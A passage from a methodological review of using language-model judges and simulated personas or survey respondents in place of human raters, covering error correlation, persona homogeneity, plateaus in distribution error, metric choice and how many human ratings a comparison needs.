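The ceiling applies only if new judges are as similar to the existing panel as its members are to each other. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading commercial models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. Their correlation of 0.44 implies a ceiling of about 2.3, however many similar models are added. Adding five weaker open models raised the effective number to 3.83, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes.

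Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures how much independent information a panel contains and does not predict the accuracy of its majority vote. On 400 pairs judged by two panels, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had an effective number of 1.41, and its majority was right 93 per cent of the time. The panel of ten open judges had an effective number of 3.75, but its majority was right 60 per cent of the time, with ties counted as wrong.

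### From judges to simulated people

All three panels measure errors against a reference label, whereas a simulated crowd should reproduce disagreement, so applying the panels' numbers to personas is an inference. If people split 55 to 45 on an item, a faithful simulated crowd has 45 per cent of its raters in the minority, and all of them would count as wrong in the judge studies.

Counting errors this way can make them correlated even among independent raters. Suppose that 5 per cent of people disagree with the majority on half the items and 45 per cent disagree on the other half. A perfect simulator's raters would be wrong together more often on the divisive items, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.21 across all the items. By the formula, any number of these raters would be equivalent to at most 4.7 independent raters, even though they reproduce human opinion exactly.

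When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean correlation was only 0.06, which suggests that differences in how divisive the items are explain little of the 0.391. Kohli also reports an effective number of 5.79 for human annotators on the same dataset. If that figure is for groups of nine people, their errors had a mean correlation of about 0.07, much lower than that of the models.

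A persona crowd could have a higher or lower correlation than these panels. Its raters usually all come from one model, which should make their mistakes more alike. Scarinci and colleagues found that three models with one prompt each reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts, so changing the model improved accuracy more than rewording the prompt. But their prompts were all meant to get the correct answer, while a persona prompt is meant to change the answer. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, two judges built on the same model were no more correlated than two built on different models, but on a second dataset they were more correlated.

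A researcher can measure the correlation in a persona crowd by having the personas rate many items that people have also rated, subtracting the human mean from each simulated rating, and correlating the resulting errors between pairs of personas. If the human means are exact, a faithful crowd has a correlation of zero. With only m human ratings per item, every persona's error includes the same error in the human mean, so even a perfect simulator would show a correlation of 1/(m + 1). With nine people per item, that is 0.10, and the crowd would seem equivalent to at most ten independent raters. The researcher should subtract this effect before attributing the correlation to the personas.

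### When personas give the same answer

Some studies have found that different personas often choose the same option. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built personas from the answers of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In each of 20 trials, 40 personas separately chose how to react to a scenario. On average, 68.5 per cent of them chose the most popular option. When Özkan asked the same model to state the whole population's distribution in one answer, the most popular option got 35.8 per cent.

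Chance can't explain the gap, because if 35.8 per cent of a population favours an option, its share in a sample of 40 has a standard error of less than 8 percentage points. But the comparison is between two ways of questioning one model. Neither figure describes how real people would react to the scenarios, and Özkan doesn't claim that either is realistic.

The direct answers may also have been too spread out. When Özkan compared simulated answers with real survey answers, distributions requested directly from three models had standard deviations 1.26 to 1.37 times the human one, while the usual method of simulating respondents gave only 0.40 to 0.56 times. If the direct answers to the scenarios had the same fault, the true share for the most popular option would lie between 35.8 and 68.5 per cent.

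Özkan did test the characters against reality once, by using them to predict a past national election. They gave the largest party 88.0 per cent of the vote, but it had received 42.6 per cent. The profiles included people's values but not the party they preferred, and Özkan notes that supporters of two quite different parties had almost the same values. Personas can differ only in ways their profiles record, so some of this failure comes from missing information. The direct method came much closer, but Özkan attributes this to the model having memorised the result of a well-known election.

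*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared participants simulated by GPT-4.1 with 3,431 real ones from 12 commercial design studies. The real participants looked at images of websites, apps or diagrams and showed where they would click first to complete a task. GPT-4.1 did the same 45 tasks by choosing from a list of the clickable areas.

| Participants | Different areas clicked per task | Evenness of clicks (0 to 1) |
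|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9.00 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1, whole group in one answer | 5.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, one persona at a time | 1.16 | 0.02 |

The personas in a simulated group together clicked an average of 1.16 different areas per task, so in most tasks they all clicked the same place. The evenness score, a normalised entropy, is 0 when everyone chooses the same area and 1 when all the areas are equally popular. The persona groups' clicks differed significantly from people's in 96 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent when the model described the whole group at once.

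Such a group would have an error curve that is flat from the first rater, like the crowd that always answers 3. The test by Kuric and colleagues may be an extreme case, because a model can treat the task as having a correct solution. Özkan likewise found the strongest concentration of answers in scenarios with one sensible answer. But answers were also concentrated in matters of taste, and 96 per cent of the characters agreed on a question about food.

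Neither changing the temperature nor describing the simulated people in more detail helped. Özkan varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, and the spread of survey answers stayed at about half the human spread. Özkan argues that raising the temperature makes each persona's own answers vary more, while the missing variation is between personas. Adding a backstory to each persona reduced the spread to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human one. Kuric and colleagues found that describing the real sample in detail made no significant difference to the clicks that GPT-4.1 predicted for a whole group.

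### More personas and wider coverage

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Yao asked seven models 100 open-ended questions, such as what is wrong with capitalism, and gave each model up to 20 personas. Another model extracted the opinions from each answer, and Yao grouped those with similar meanings.

Most of the gain in diversity came from a single sentence stating the persona's occupation. Adding a name, age, race and location did not consistently increase diversity, and reduced it in some models. Increasing the number of personas from 5 to 20 barely changed the average distance in meaning between two opinions. But when Yao divided the 20 personas into four random groups of five, between 59 and 82 per cent of the opinion categories in one group had no close match in another. Yao concludes that adding personas widens the range of opinions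 more effectively than describing each persona in more detail.

The small change in average distance isn't a reason to avoid using more personas, because the expected distance between two randomly chosen opinions doesn't depend on how many opinions there are, just as a sample's expected variance doesn't grow with its size. If the 15 new personas differ from one another about as much as the first five did, the average stays about the same even though the crowd covers more opinions.

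The evidence for wider coverage also needs a baseline, since two samples of opinions will always differ somewhat. When Yao split one model's answers without personas into random halves, about 30 per cent of the categories in one half had no match in the other. But each half came from the equivalent of ten answers, while the groups of personas had five each. Smaller samples miss more categories by chance, so group size may explain part of the difference between this 30 per cent and the 59 to 82 per cent for the groups of personas.

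| Study | Result for personas | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Özkan, scenarios | 68.5% chose one option | The same model's direct estimate, 35.8% |
| Özkan, election | 88.0% for the largest party | The official result, 42.6% |
| Kuric and colleagues | 1.16 areas clicked per task | Real participants, 9.00 |
| Yao | 59–82% of categories unmatched between groups of five | Random halves of one model's answers without personas, about 30% |

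Only the election study and the click study compare personas with people, and in both the personas agreed with one another far too much. Yao's study compares models with each other and records which opinions appear at all, but not how common each one is. Yao points out that covering a range of viewpoints doesn't guarantee that their shares match those in a population.

The two kinds of result are compatible. Twenty personas can give 20 different reasons for disliking a comment and still all rate it 4. In an open-ended study each different reason adds to the coverage, but a five-point scale has only five categories, and a few raters who disagree can fill them all. A rating distribution depends on the share of raters in each category, and a crowd can use all five while still putting far too many of its ratings in the middle.

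## Simulated survey respondents compared with real surveys

Opinion surveys are useful for finding a simulator's own errors. Hundreds or thousands of people answer each question, so the sampling floor is much lower than for the crowdsourced comments, which had about nine ratings each. If the error on a survey question levels off well above zero, noise in the human answers is unlikely to be the reason. However, many of these studies cover only a few questions, so they are more informative about the number of respondents needed than about the number of items.

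### Four questions and eleven models

Wang and colleagues used a framework they call ReliMap to test eleven language models on four questions. Three come from international social surveys, and the fourth is about the coffee company's share-price collapse mentioned earlier.

| Task | Question | People | Items in a full profile | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Which party Germans feel closest to | 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
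| Immigration | How immigrants affect the country's development | 9,994 | 200 | 5 |
| Religion | Whether religious organisations have too much power | 500 | 80 | 5 |
| Media | Attitude to the share-price collapse | 150 | 30 | 5 |

Each simulated respondent is based on one real person. The prompt lists that person's details and answers to other survey questions, or a social media user's 30 most recent posts, and the model predicts the missing answer. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so differences between simulated respondents come almost entirely from their profiles.

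Without any profile, the models' total variation distance from the human answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.83, and no model did well on everything. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the lowest distance on immigration, 0.13, but its distance on the share-price collapse was 0.61.

Wang and colleagues tested how many respondents a simulation needs by giving the models full profiles and drawing random groups of different sizes. They compared each group's predicted answers with the real answers of everyone in the dataset and averaged the results over five random seeds. For a human baseline, they did the same with real answers in place of the predictions.

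### Where the error levels off

The human baseline fell steadily towards zero as the groups grew, while every model levelled off above it. Wang and colleagues put stabilisation at around 50 to 100 respondents. They published the underlying figures for three models on the party question.

| Simulated respondents | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.380 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 0.191 | 0.326 | 0.163 |
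| 100 | 0.174 | 0.330 | 0.181 |
| 150 | 0.170 | 0.287 | 0.154 |
| 200 | 0.169 | 0.316 | 0.152 |
| 250 | 0.161 | 0.313 | 0.151 |

For Qwen3-235B, the larger of the two Qwen models in the table, 93 per cent of the total fall had occurred by 50 respondents. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 54 per cent at 50 respondents and 80 per cent at 100.

GPT-4.1's distance may fall more slowly partly because it starts low. If the nine parties had 30, 20, 20, 10, 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 per cent of the population's support, a random group of ten real people would have an expected distance of about 0.30 from the population, more than GPT-4.1's 0.226. GPT-4.1 can't really represent the population better than randomly chosen people do, so either its five groups of ten were close to the population by chance or its answers varied too little. In both cases, its curve starts too low to show how much the first few dozen respondents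 help.

With the same party shares, a group of 50 real people would be about 0.14 from the population, and a group of 250 would be about 0.05 from it. At 250 respondents, the three models are therefore about three to six times as far from the population as real people would be.

Five seeds also leave too much noise to locate the plateau precisely. When simulated respondents choose certain parties clearly more often than humans do, the distance is the share of simulated respondents who choose those parties minus the human share. With 100 respondents, a share can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and averaging five groups reduces this to about 2 points. The rise in Qwen3-235B's distance from 0.163 to 0.181 between 50 and 100 respondents is well within that noise, as are most of the later changes.

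Another experiment in the same paper, which apparently used all 1,000 respondents, gives better evidence for a plateau. With full profiles, the distances were 0.155 for GPT-4.1, 0.315 for Qwen3-8B and 0.154 for Qwen3-235B, each within 0.006 of the distance for 250 respondents.

Part of the remaining error may come from greedy decoding. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain profile would answer yes, and the model estimates this correctly. Greedy decoding makes every simulated person with that profile say yes, so the crowd's share of yes answers is 40 percentage points too high. Wang and colleagues repeated some experiments with random sampling, at a temperature of 0.6, but reported only how often the predictions were right for individuals. It is therefore still unknown whether random sampling would lower the plateau.

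For two of the four tasks, the curve has to flatten early because the population is small. The media task has only 150 people, so a group of 100 includes two-thirds of them. If nobody appears twice in a group, its sampling error is about 42 per cent smaller than for 100 people from a very large population. The reduction is about 10 per cent for the religion task, which has 500 people. A plateau at 100 in the media task is therefore weak evidence of how many respondents a simulation of the wider public would need.

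The reference data for the media task are also less certain. GPT-4o labelled people's attitudes from their posts about the collapse, and Wang and colleagues checked 20 of these labels by hand. All 20 were right, but there would be about a 12% chance of that even if GPT-4o mislabelled one post in ten.

### The plateau under other measures

Wang and colleagues report that three other measures also stabilise on the party question. The published figures only partly support this.

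| Simulated respondents | GPT-4.1: KL divergence | GPT-4.1: earth mover's distance | Qwen3-235B: KL divergence | Qwen3-235B: earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56 | 0.49 | 3.86 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 3.51 | 0.49 | 1.94 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 0.42 | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| 150 | 1.95 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 1.74 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 250 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.24 | 0.35 |

KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the human share qₖ of each option with the simulated share pₖ:

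KL = Σₖ qₖ × ln(qₖ / pₖ).

By this measure, GPT-4.1 had hardly improved at 50 respondents and was still improving sharply between 200 and 250. Qwen3-235B's divergence rose to 1.24 at 250 respondents, but was 0.50 in the experiment that apparently used all 1,000 people.

The reason is probably empty categories. If some people support a party but no simulated respondent does, pₖ is zero and the divergence is infinite. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) rejected the measure because of this problem in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* and used Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is above zero for any option with support in either one.

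The published divergences are all finite, so Wang and colleagues must have replaced the zeros with a small number. If that number was 10⁻¹⁰, a party with 4 per cent of the human support and no simulated supporters would add 0.79 to the divergence. A single supporter among 250 simulated respondents would cut this to 0.09 but change the total variation distance by at most 0.004. A few respondents choosing a previously missing party could therefore have caused most of GPT-4.1's late fall in divergence, even if the total variation distance had already levelled off.

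KL divergence is still a useful warning for anyone interested in minority views. Even a perfect simulator needs 299 simulated respondents for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one supporter of a party with 1 per cent support. With 50, it would miss that party about 60 per cent of the time. The estimate of 50 to 100 respondents applies to the main features of a distribution and is too low for rare answers.

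Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, goes up and down as respondents are added instead of settling. For example, GPT-4.1's distance was lower at 150 respondents than at 250. But the measure requires distances between the answer options, and political parties have no agreed order. Wang and colleagues appear to have used the options' numbers as positions on a scale, because GPT-4.1's distance without profiles was 1.56, and it could not exceed 1 if every change of party counted as one step.

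Under that numbering, mistaking a supporter of the liberal FDP for a supporter of the far-right AfD counts as one step, while mistaking a supporter of the conservative CDU/CSU for an AfD supporter counts as five. Listing the parties in another order would change the results even if the answers stayed the same. Earth mover's distance would suit the immigration and religion questions better because their answers are ordered, but the published comparison of measures covers only the party question.

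### What fuller profiles change

For GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B, adding information about each person reduced the error far more than adding people did. The figures below are total variation distances for the party question, using randomly chosen parts of each profile.

| Share of the profile in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.271 |
| 20% | 0.298 | 0.344 | 0.287 |
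| 40% | 0.257 | 0.340 | 0.219 |
| 60% | 0.175 | 0.293 | 0.132 |
| 80% | 0.201 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 100% | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.154 |

A full profile lowered GPT-4.1's distance by 0.52, while going from 10 to 250 respondents lowered it by 0.06. Without profiles, Qwen3-235B had a much lower distance than GPT-4.1, and adding a full profile reduced it by 0.12, less than the 0.17 reduction from the extra respondents. When Wang and colleagues varied both together, the distance still levelled off quickly as respondents were added, but generally at a lower value with fuller profiles.

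The improvement wasn't steady. All three models did worse with 80 per cent of the profile than with 60 per cent, and two did better with 60 per cent than with the full profile. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra details can be redundant, conflict with one another or make the prompt harder to use. If the models received the same random selections of details, an unlucky selection could also have affected all three.

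Some profile items predict answers much better than others. On the party question, the most informative fifth of the items carried about 53 per cent of the predictive information, measured one item at a time. Half the items carried 45 per cent of it when chosen at random, but 86 per cent when the selection favoured informative ones. Identifying the informative items requires people's answers to the target question, so a researcher simulating a new survey would have to guess which they are.

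Better predictions for individuals didn't always make the crowd more realistic. Wang and colleagues tracked three models through 69 increases in profile length, and in 26 per cent of them, either individual accuracy or the fit of the distribution improved while the other worsened. On the immigration question, for example, one longer profile made Qwen3-235B more accurate about individuals but raised the share answering "quite good" from 35 to 44 per cent, further from the human share of 31 per cent.

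A model's accuracy about individuals can differ from its accuracy about the distribution because errors about individuals can cancel in a crowd. If a model swaps the answers of a person who says yes and one who says no, it is wrong about both but has the right distribution. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of a profile's members say yes, always answering yes is right for 60 per cent of them. Answering yes at random 60 per cent of the time is right for only 52 per cent, but it gives the correct distribution. Uniform answers therefore score higher on individual accuracy, even though they make a simulated crowd too narrow.

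Still, 26 per cent is less than the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated, and some of the changes were small enough to be noise.

### Two hundred respondents, or ten thousand

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) arrived at a different minimum in an earlier study, *Random Silicon Sampling*. They used GPT-3.5 to simulate Americans' choice between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Ten simulations of 5,441 respondents gave Biden an average of 57.4 per cent, close to the 59 per cent in the real survey. When they tried smaller samples, Trump came out ahead with 108 respondents, but 217 gave a result close to the survey, so they recommended starting with about 200.

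Ordinary sampling error can explain this. If GPT-3.5 picks Biden 57.4 per cent of the time, Trump will lead in about 6 per cent of samples of 108, and Sun and colleagues tried many sample sizes, which gave such a result more chances to appear. A simulation would need about 120 respondents to name the right winner 95 per cent of the time with this margin, but about 1,700 if the split were 52 to 48. The figure of 200 depends on how close the vote was, so it doesn't apply to simulated respondents in general.

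The full simulation matched the human distribution on only one of ten other questions, so a large sample didn't correct GPT-3.5's errors there either. For example, 90 per cent of simulated respondents said that growing racial diversity makes the country a better place to live, compared with about 55 per cent of both White and Black respondents in the real survey.

Chapala and colleagues repeated this approach with newer models, again simulating 5,441 respondents. Their average Jensen-Shannon divergence ranged from 0.090 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.180 for Llama-3.1-8B. Redrawing the sample of profiles typically changed the average divergence by only 0.0008, so the errors were highly repeatable and more than a hundred times larger than the variation between samples.

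The comparisons so far cover one question at a time, but a researcher may also want simulated people whose combinations of answers resemble those of real people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this on two American surveys with 100 questions each. For every real person, they found the most similar simulated person and measured how much the two sets of answers differed. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on the people the simulation represents worst, and divided it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours. A second, equally large group of real people scores 1.00, and higher scores are worse.

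The results for a subset of one survey show what happens as the simulated crowd grows while the human group stays at 100.

| Source of simulated respondents | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Human answers shuffled independently | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The method in the last row draws each answer separately from the human distribution for that question, without a language model, so a simulated person might combine strong religious belief with never praying. These simulated people still represented the real ones better than the models did.

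This error keeps falling between 50 and 100 respondents without levelling off, because each new respondent can only bring the nearest match closer. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate by rough extrapolation that the three models would need 500,000 to 700,000 respondents to reach 1.00. Reaching 1.00 by adding respondents wouldn't make the models realistic, since the independently drawn answers also reach it with 10,000 respondents.

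### Human halves as a yardstick

The differences between groups of real people give a standard for judging the error that remains at a plateau.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological questionnaires, including the one on belief in a just world mentioned earlier. Cummins tested 252 set-ups, which varied the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and how the prompt presented the questions. Cummins also split the 85 real participants into random halves 2,000 times to measure how much the halves differed by chance. All Wasserstein distances are fractions of the scale's full range.

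| Questionnaire | Between human halves | 95% of splits | Average over set-ups | Middle 95% of set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04–0.36 |
| Difference in gut feelings towards two racial groups | 0.03 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.12 |

On the first questionnaire, the average set-up was about four times as far from the human answers as the two human halves were from each other. A distance of 0.19 is 5.7 points on the questionnaire's scale of 6 to 36. An error curve that settled at 0.19 would look as flat as one that settled at 0.05, but the two can be told apart using the human interval. A distance of 0.19 is far outside the range that chance produces between groups of people, while a set-up at 0.08 might be no worse than another human sample.

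The interval somewhat favours the models because each human half contains only 42 or 43 people, while a simulated sample of 85 is compared with all 85 participants. By the square-root law, two human groups of 85 would differ by about 0.035, not 0.05. A set-up that scores 0.08 would then fall outside the interval for groups of that size, roughly 0.01 to 0.06.

With few people, an interval can also be too wide to rule anything out. When Cummins used one half of the participants to predict the correlation between the two questionnaires in the other half, the prediction was typically off by 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulated samples. These errors are similar mostly because 42 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

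Trying many set-ups makes lucky matches more likely. In 99.7 per cent of the splits, at least one set-up predicted the correlation better than the other human half did, though on average only 45 per cent of set-ups did so. A good match on one questionnaire also did little to predict a good match on the other, with a correlation of 0.12 between the two sets of Wasserstein distances. A researcher who picks the best of many set-ups should therefore test it again on new questions.

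A model can predict half of a human sample better than the other half does because both halves contain sampling noise and the model's prediction has none of its own. In one case from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model's ranking of survey questions by ideological differences had a correlation of 0.47 with half the human sample, while the two halves had a correlation of only 0.35 with each other. The model still fell short of a perfect, noise-free prediction, which would have a correlation of about √0.35, or 0.59, with a half-sample.

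Researchers can also use human answers to set a minimum standard, based on what they could achieve without a language model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) simulated 100 Lithuanian employees with 37 models and gave each simulation a similarity score, based partly on distributions and correlations. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the same employees' real answers and 0.82 for a statistical method that imitates the distributions and correlations in other employees' answers.

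*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human participants in an experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. For the number of packets bought, no model came closer to the human distributions than a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every experimental condition. Some models did worse than this baseline even though they matched the human averages well.

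### Human groups of 5, 10 and 20

Small human groups can make a simulator look better than it is if researchers treat the absence of a significant difference as agreement. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to each cross a road in front of a self-driving car six times, with different car behaviour and signals. They then used a language model that can interpret video to create a persona based on each person, and had the personas make the same crossings in a simulator.

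People started to cross after 5.07 seconds on average and the personas after 5.25 seconds, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.85). Gui and colleagues also compared personas with smaller human groups and found significant differences in some comparisons with groups of five, but none with groups of ten. They conclude that personas imitate people more reliably as the comparison group grows.

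The personas did not change between these comparisons, so the pattern probably comes from the human groups. Five people can easily be slower or faster than average by chance, and these differences cancel when a slow group and a fast group are combined. Comparing different groups of five real people would show whether they differ as much as the personas do.

A p-value of 0.85 means that a difference in averages at least this large would be common if there were no real difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. If all 120 crossings in each group were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from the personas being 0.15 seconds faster to 0.51 seconds slower. Crossings by the same person are probably similar, which would widen the interval. In the extreme case where a person's six crossings give no more information than one, it would run from about 0.7 seconds faster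 to 1.0 second slower.

The test also compared only typical crossing times. The personas' times varied less than half as much as people's, with a standard deviation of 0.72 seconds against 1.67. People and personas also reacted differently to particular situations. The difference was significant when the car stopped and showed animated eyes looking at the pedestrian (p = 0.002).

An equivalence test is better suited to showing agreement. The researcher first sets the largest acceptable difference, then tests whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes basing this limit on how much human annotators vary among themselves. With a limit of half a second for the crossing times, the personas would pass if all the crossings were independent but fail if each person's six crossings counted as one. As with items and raters, more crossings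 by the same 20 people can't fully replace more people.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), which compares models with human annotators, reports that showing a model is equivalent to people takes substantially more items than showing it is no worse. In simulations with models that were less noisy than people, 98 per cent passed the "no worse" test and 3 per cent passed the equivalence test. Lower noise is an improvement in ordinary labelling, but in a simulated crowd it is the same fault as the personas' narrow range of crossing times, so these models should fail the equivalence test.

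## How many human ratings the comparison needs

Simulated ratings are cheap enough that a researcher can add them until their sampling noise no longer matters, but human ratings are expensive. The square-root law implies that a human reference distribution with only a few ratings per item stays noisy no matter how large the simulated crowd is. That noise can change the conclusion about a simulator even when the simulator stays the same.

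### The same simulator against fewer people

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, kept the answers of 32 models fixed and changed only how many of the 100 people who labelled each item counted towards the reference. They expressed the variety in the models' errors as the number of independent people whose errors would vary as much. On one task, the 32 models were equivalent to 6.5 people when the reference used all 100 labels per item, 5.1 when it used ten and 4.4 when it used five. A reference based on few labels has more error of its own, and every model's measured error includes it, so the models look more alike than they are.

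Having too few human ratings also lowers a model's correlation with the human average. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model with people's ratings of how safe the scenes in images look. It puts the reliability of a single rating at only 0.138, so even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.74 with the average ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this ceiling corresponds to about seven ratings per image, and 27 would raise it to 0.90. The model's actual correlation was 0.26, which is low even against this ceiling. But a correlation of 0.70 would look mediocre to a reader who assumed a ceiling of 1, even though it would be close to the highest these ratings allow.

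Finding out which items divide people takes even more ratings. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* compares the disagreement measured from a few labels with the disagreement among 100 people on the same item. The correlation was 0.44 with three labels, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20.

Studies like these need datasets with far more ratings than usual, so that researchers can discard some at random and see what changes. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues collected about 120 ratings per conversation in one part of the dataset and about 70 in the other, partly to let others resample them at more typical sizes. Because few such datasets exist, other researchers fit a statistical model to a dataset with fewer ratings per item and use the model to generate the extra ratings.

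### A contest with a known winner

Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, introduced a simulator for this purpose, the Variance Estimation Toolkit. It stages a contest between two models, A and B, in which A is better by design:

1. For each item, the toolkit draws a mean and a standard deviation for people's ratings.
2. It draws K human ratings of the item from a normal distribution with those values.
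3. It draws K answers for model A from the same distribution, so A is a perfect simulator.
4. It draws K answers for model B after shifting the item's mean up or down by a random amount, no larger than a chosen limit ε.
5. It scores both models against the human ratings and records the difference.

The toolkit repeats the contest thousands of times. It also runs a version that mixes the two models' answers so that neither is better. The p-value is the share of mixed contests that give a difference at least as large as the real ones. If the p-value is below 0.05, the dataset is large enough to detect that A is better.

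Wein and colleagues tested datasets of 1,000 items with five ratings each. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, then fitted the toolkit to seven real datasets and varied both the number of items and the number of ratings per item. The total number of ratings needed depended heavily on how similar the models were. With data modelled on ratings of toxic comments, separating the models by MAE took 500 ratings in total when ε was 0.2, 2,000 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.05. With data modelled on Amazon reviews, it took 1,000, 4,000 and 40,000. So even for one measure, no single number of ratings makes a dataset large enough.

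In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues adapted the toolkit to categorical answers. For each item, their version draws the share of people who give each answer from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. Model A uses the same shares, while Model B mixes them with random shares, which have weight ε. The five datasets come from four collections, because the last collection supplies two separate questions.

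| Collection | Items | Raters | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 | Toxicity |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 | Safety |
| D3code | 4,554 items | 4,309, from 21 countries | Offensiveness |
| Jobs | 2,000 tweets about work | 5 per tweet | Point of view; job changes |

### More items or more ratings per item

Pandita and colleagues tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and divided each in many ways, with between 1 and 500 ratings per item. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the two models when ε was 0.3, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

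| Dataset | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Jobs, point of view | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Jobs, job changes | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

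Comparisons using total variation distance never required more than 1,000 ratings, and always worked best with far more than ten per item. Korn and Welty conclude that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the researcher divides them well, and that the usual three to five per item are often too few. According to Pandita and colleagues, the habit of collecting three to five ratings per item comes from research on labels for training models, not for evaluating them.

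The two measures favour different designs because a majority vote discards most of the information in extra ratings. Suppose 70 per cent of people find a comment toxic. A perfect simulator rates it toxic 70 per cent of the time, and a slightly flawed one does so 64 per cent of the time. With one human and one simulated rating, the perfect simulator agrees with the human 58 per cent of the time and the flawed one 55.6 per cent, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. With 101 ratings on each side, both simulators' majorities almost always match the human majority, and the gap shrinks to about 0.2 points. Extra ratings of that comment therefore make the flaw harder to detect, and the money would be better spent on rating other comments.

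Total variation distance, by contrast, shows a larger relative gap between the simulators as the number of ratings grows. With one rating on each side, its expected value is 0.42 for the perfect simulator and 0.44 for the flawed one, a difference of 6 per cent. With 101 ratings, the values are about 0.05 and 0.07, so the flawed simulator is about 40 per cent worse. The extra ratings reduce the noise that affects both simulators, so the flaw accounts for more of the distance.

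The question about job changes is an exception, since accuracy did best there with 100 ratings per item. It has 12 possible answers, and when opinions are spread over that many, a few ratings often don't show which is most popular.

The table shows which design had the lowest p-value, but designs with fewer ratings per item did not necessarily fail, so the case against three to five ratings is less simple than the table suggests. Pandita and colleagues also show how often the better model won with a total of 2,500 ratings modelled on Toxicity.

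| Ratings per item | Items | A wins on accuracy | A wins on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The first row has the same result twice because, with one rating on each side, both measures record only whether the two ratings match. Accuracy then gets steadily worse, partly because two models often tie when there are few items. Total variation distance is worst between about 5 and 25 ratings per item, and a single rating works almost as well as 250. In this example, five and ten ratings per item are both poor choices, and using "more than ten" does not ensure reliable results.

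The best designs for total variation distance also contain very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings, at 120 per item, covers about eight comments, and the best design for the question about job changes covers a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because B's flaws follow the same random pattern on every item. A real simulator might do well on most comments and badly on sarcastic ones. If it does badly on a tenth of all comments, a sample of eight will contain none of them 43 per cent of the time. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their recommendations on newly collected human data, which they say would cost too much.

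Earlier research favoured spreading ratings over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends one rating per item, based on a fixed-budget comparison. It used professional translators' ratings of up to 15 machine translation systems, with three ratings available for each translation. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document also made the rankings much more stable, roughly doubling stability for English to German.

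That advice doesn't conflict with the results for total variation distance, because the translation study only ranks systems by their average scores. Its recommendation also depends on the raters being trained experts, and according to the study, other kinds of rater may need a different design.

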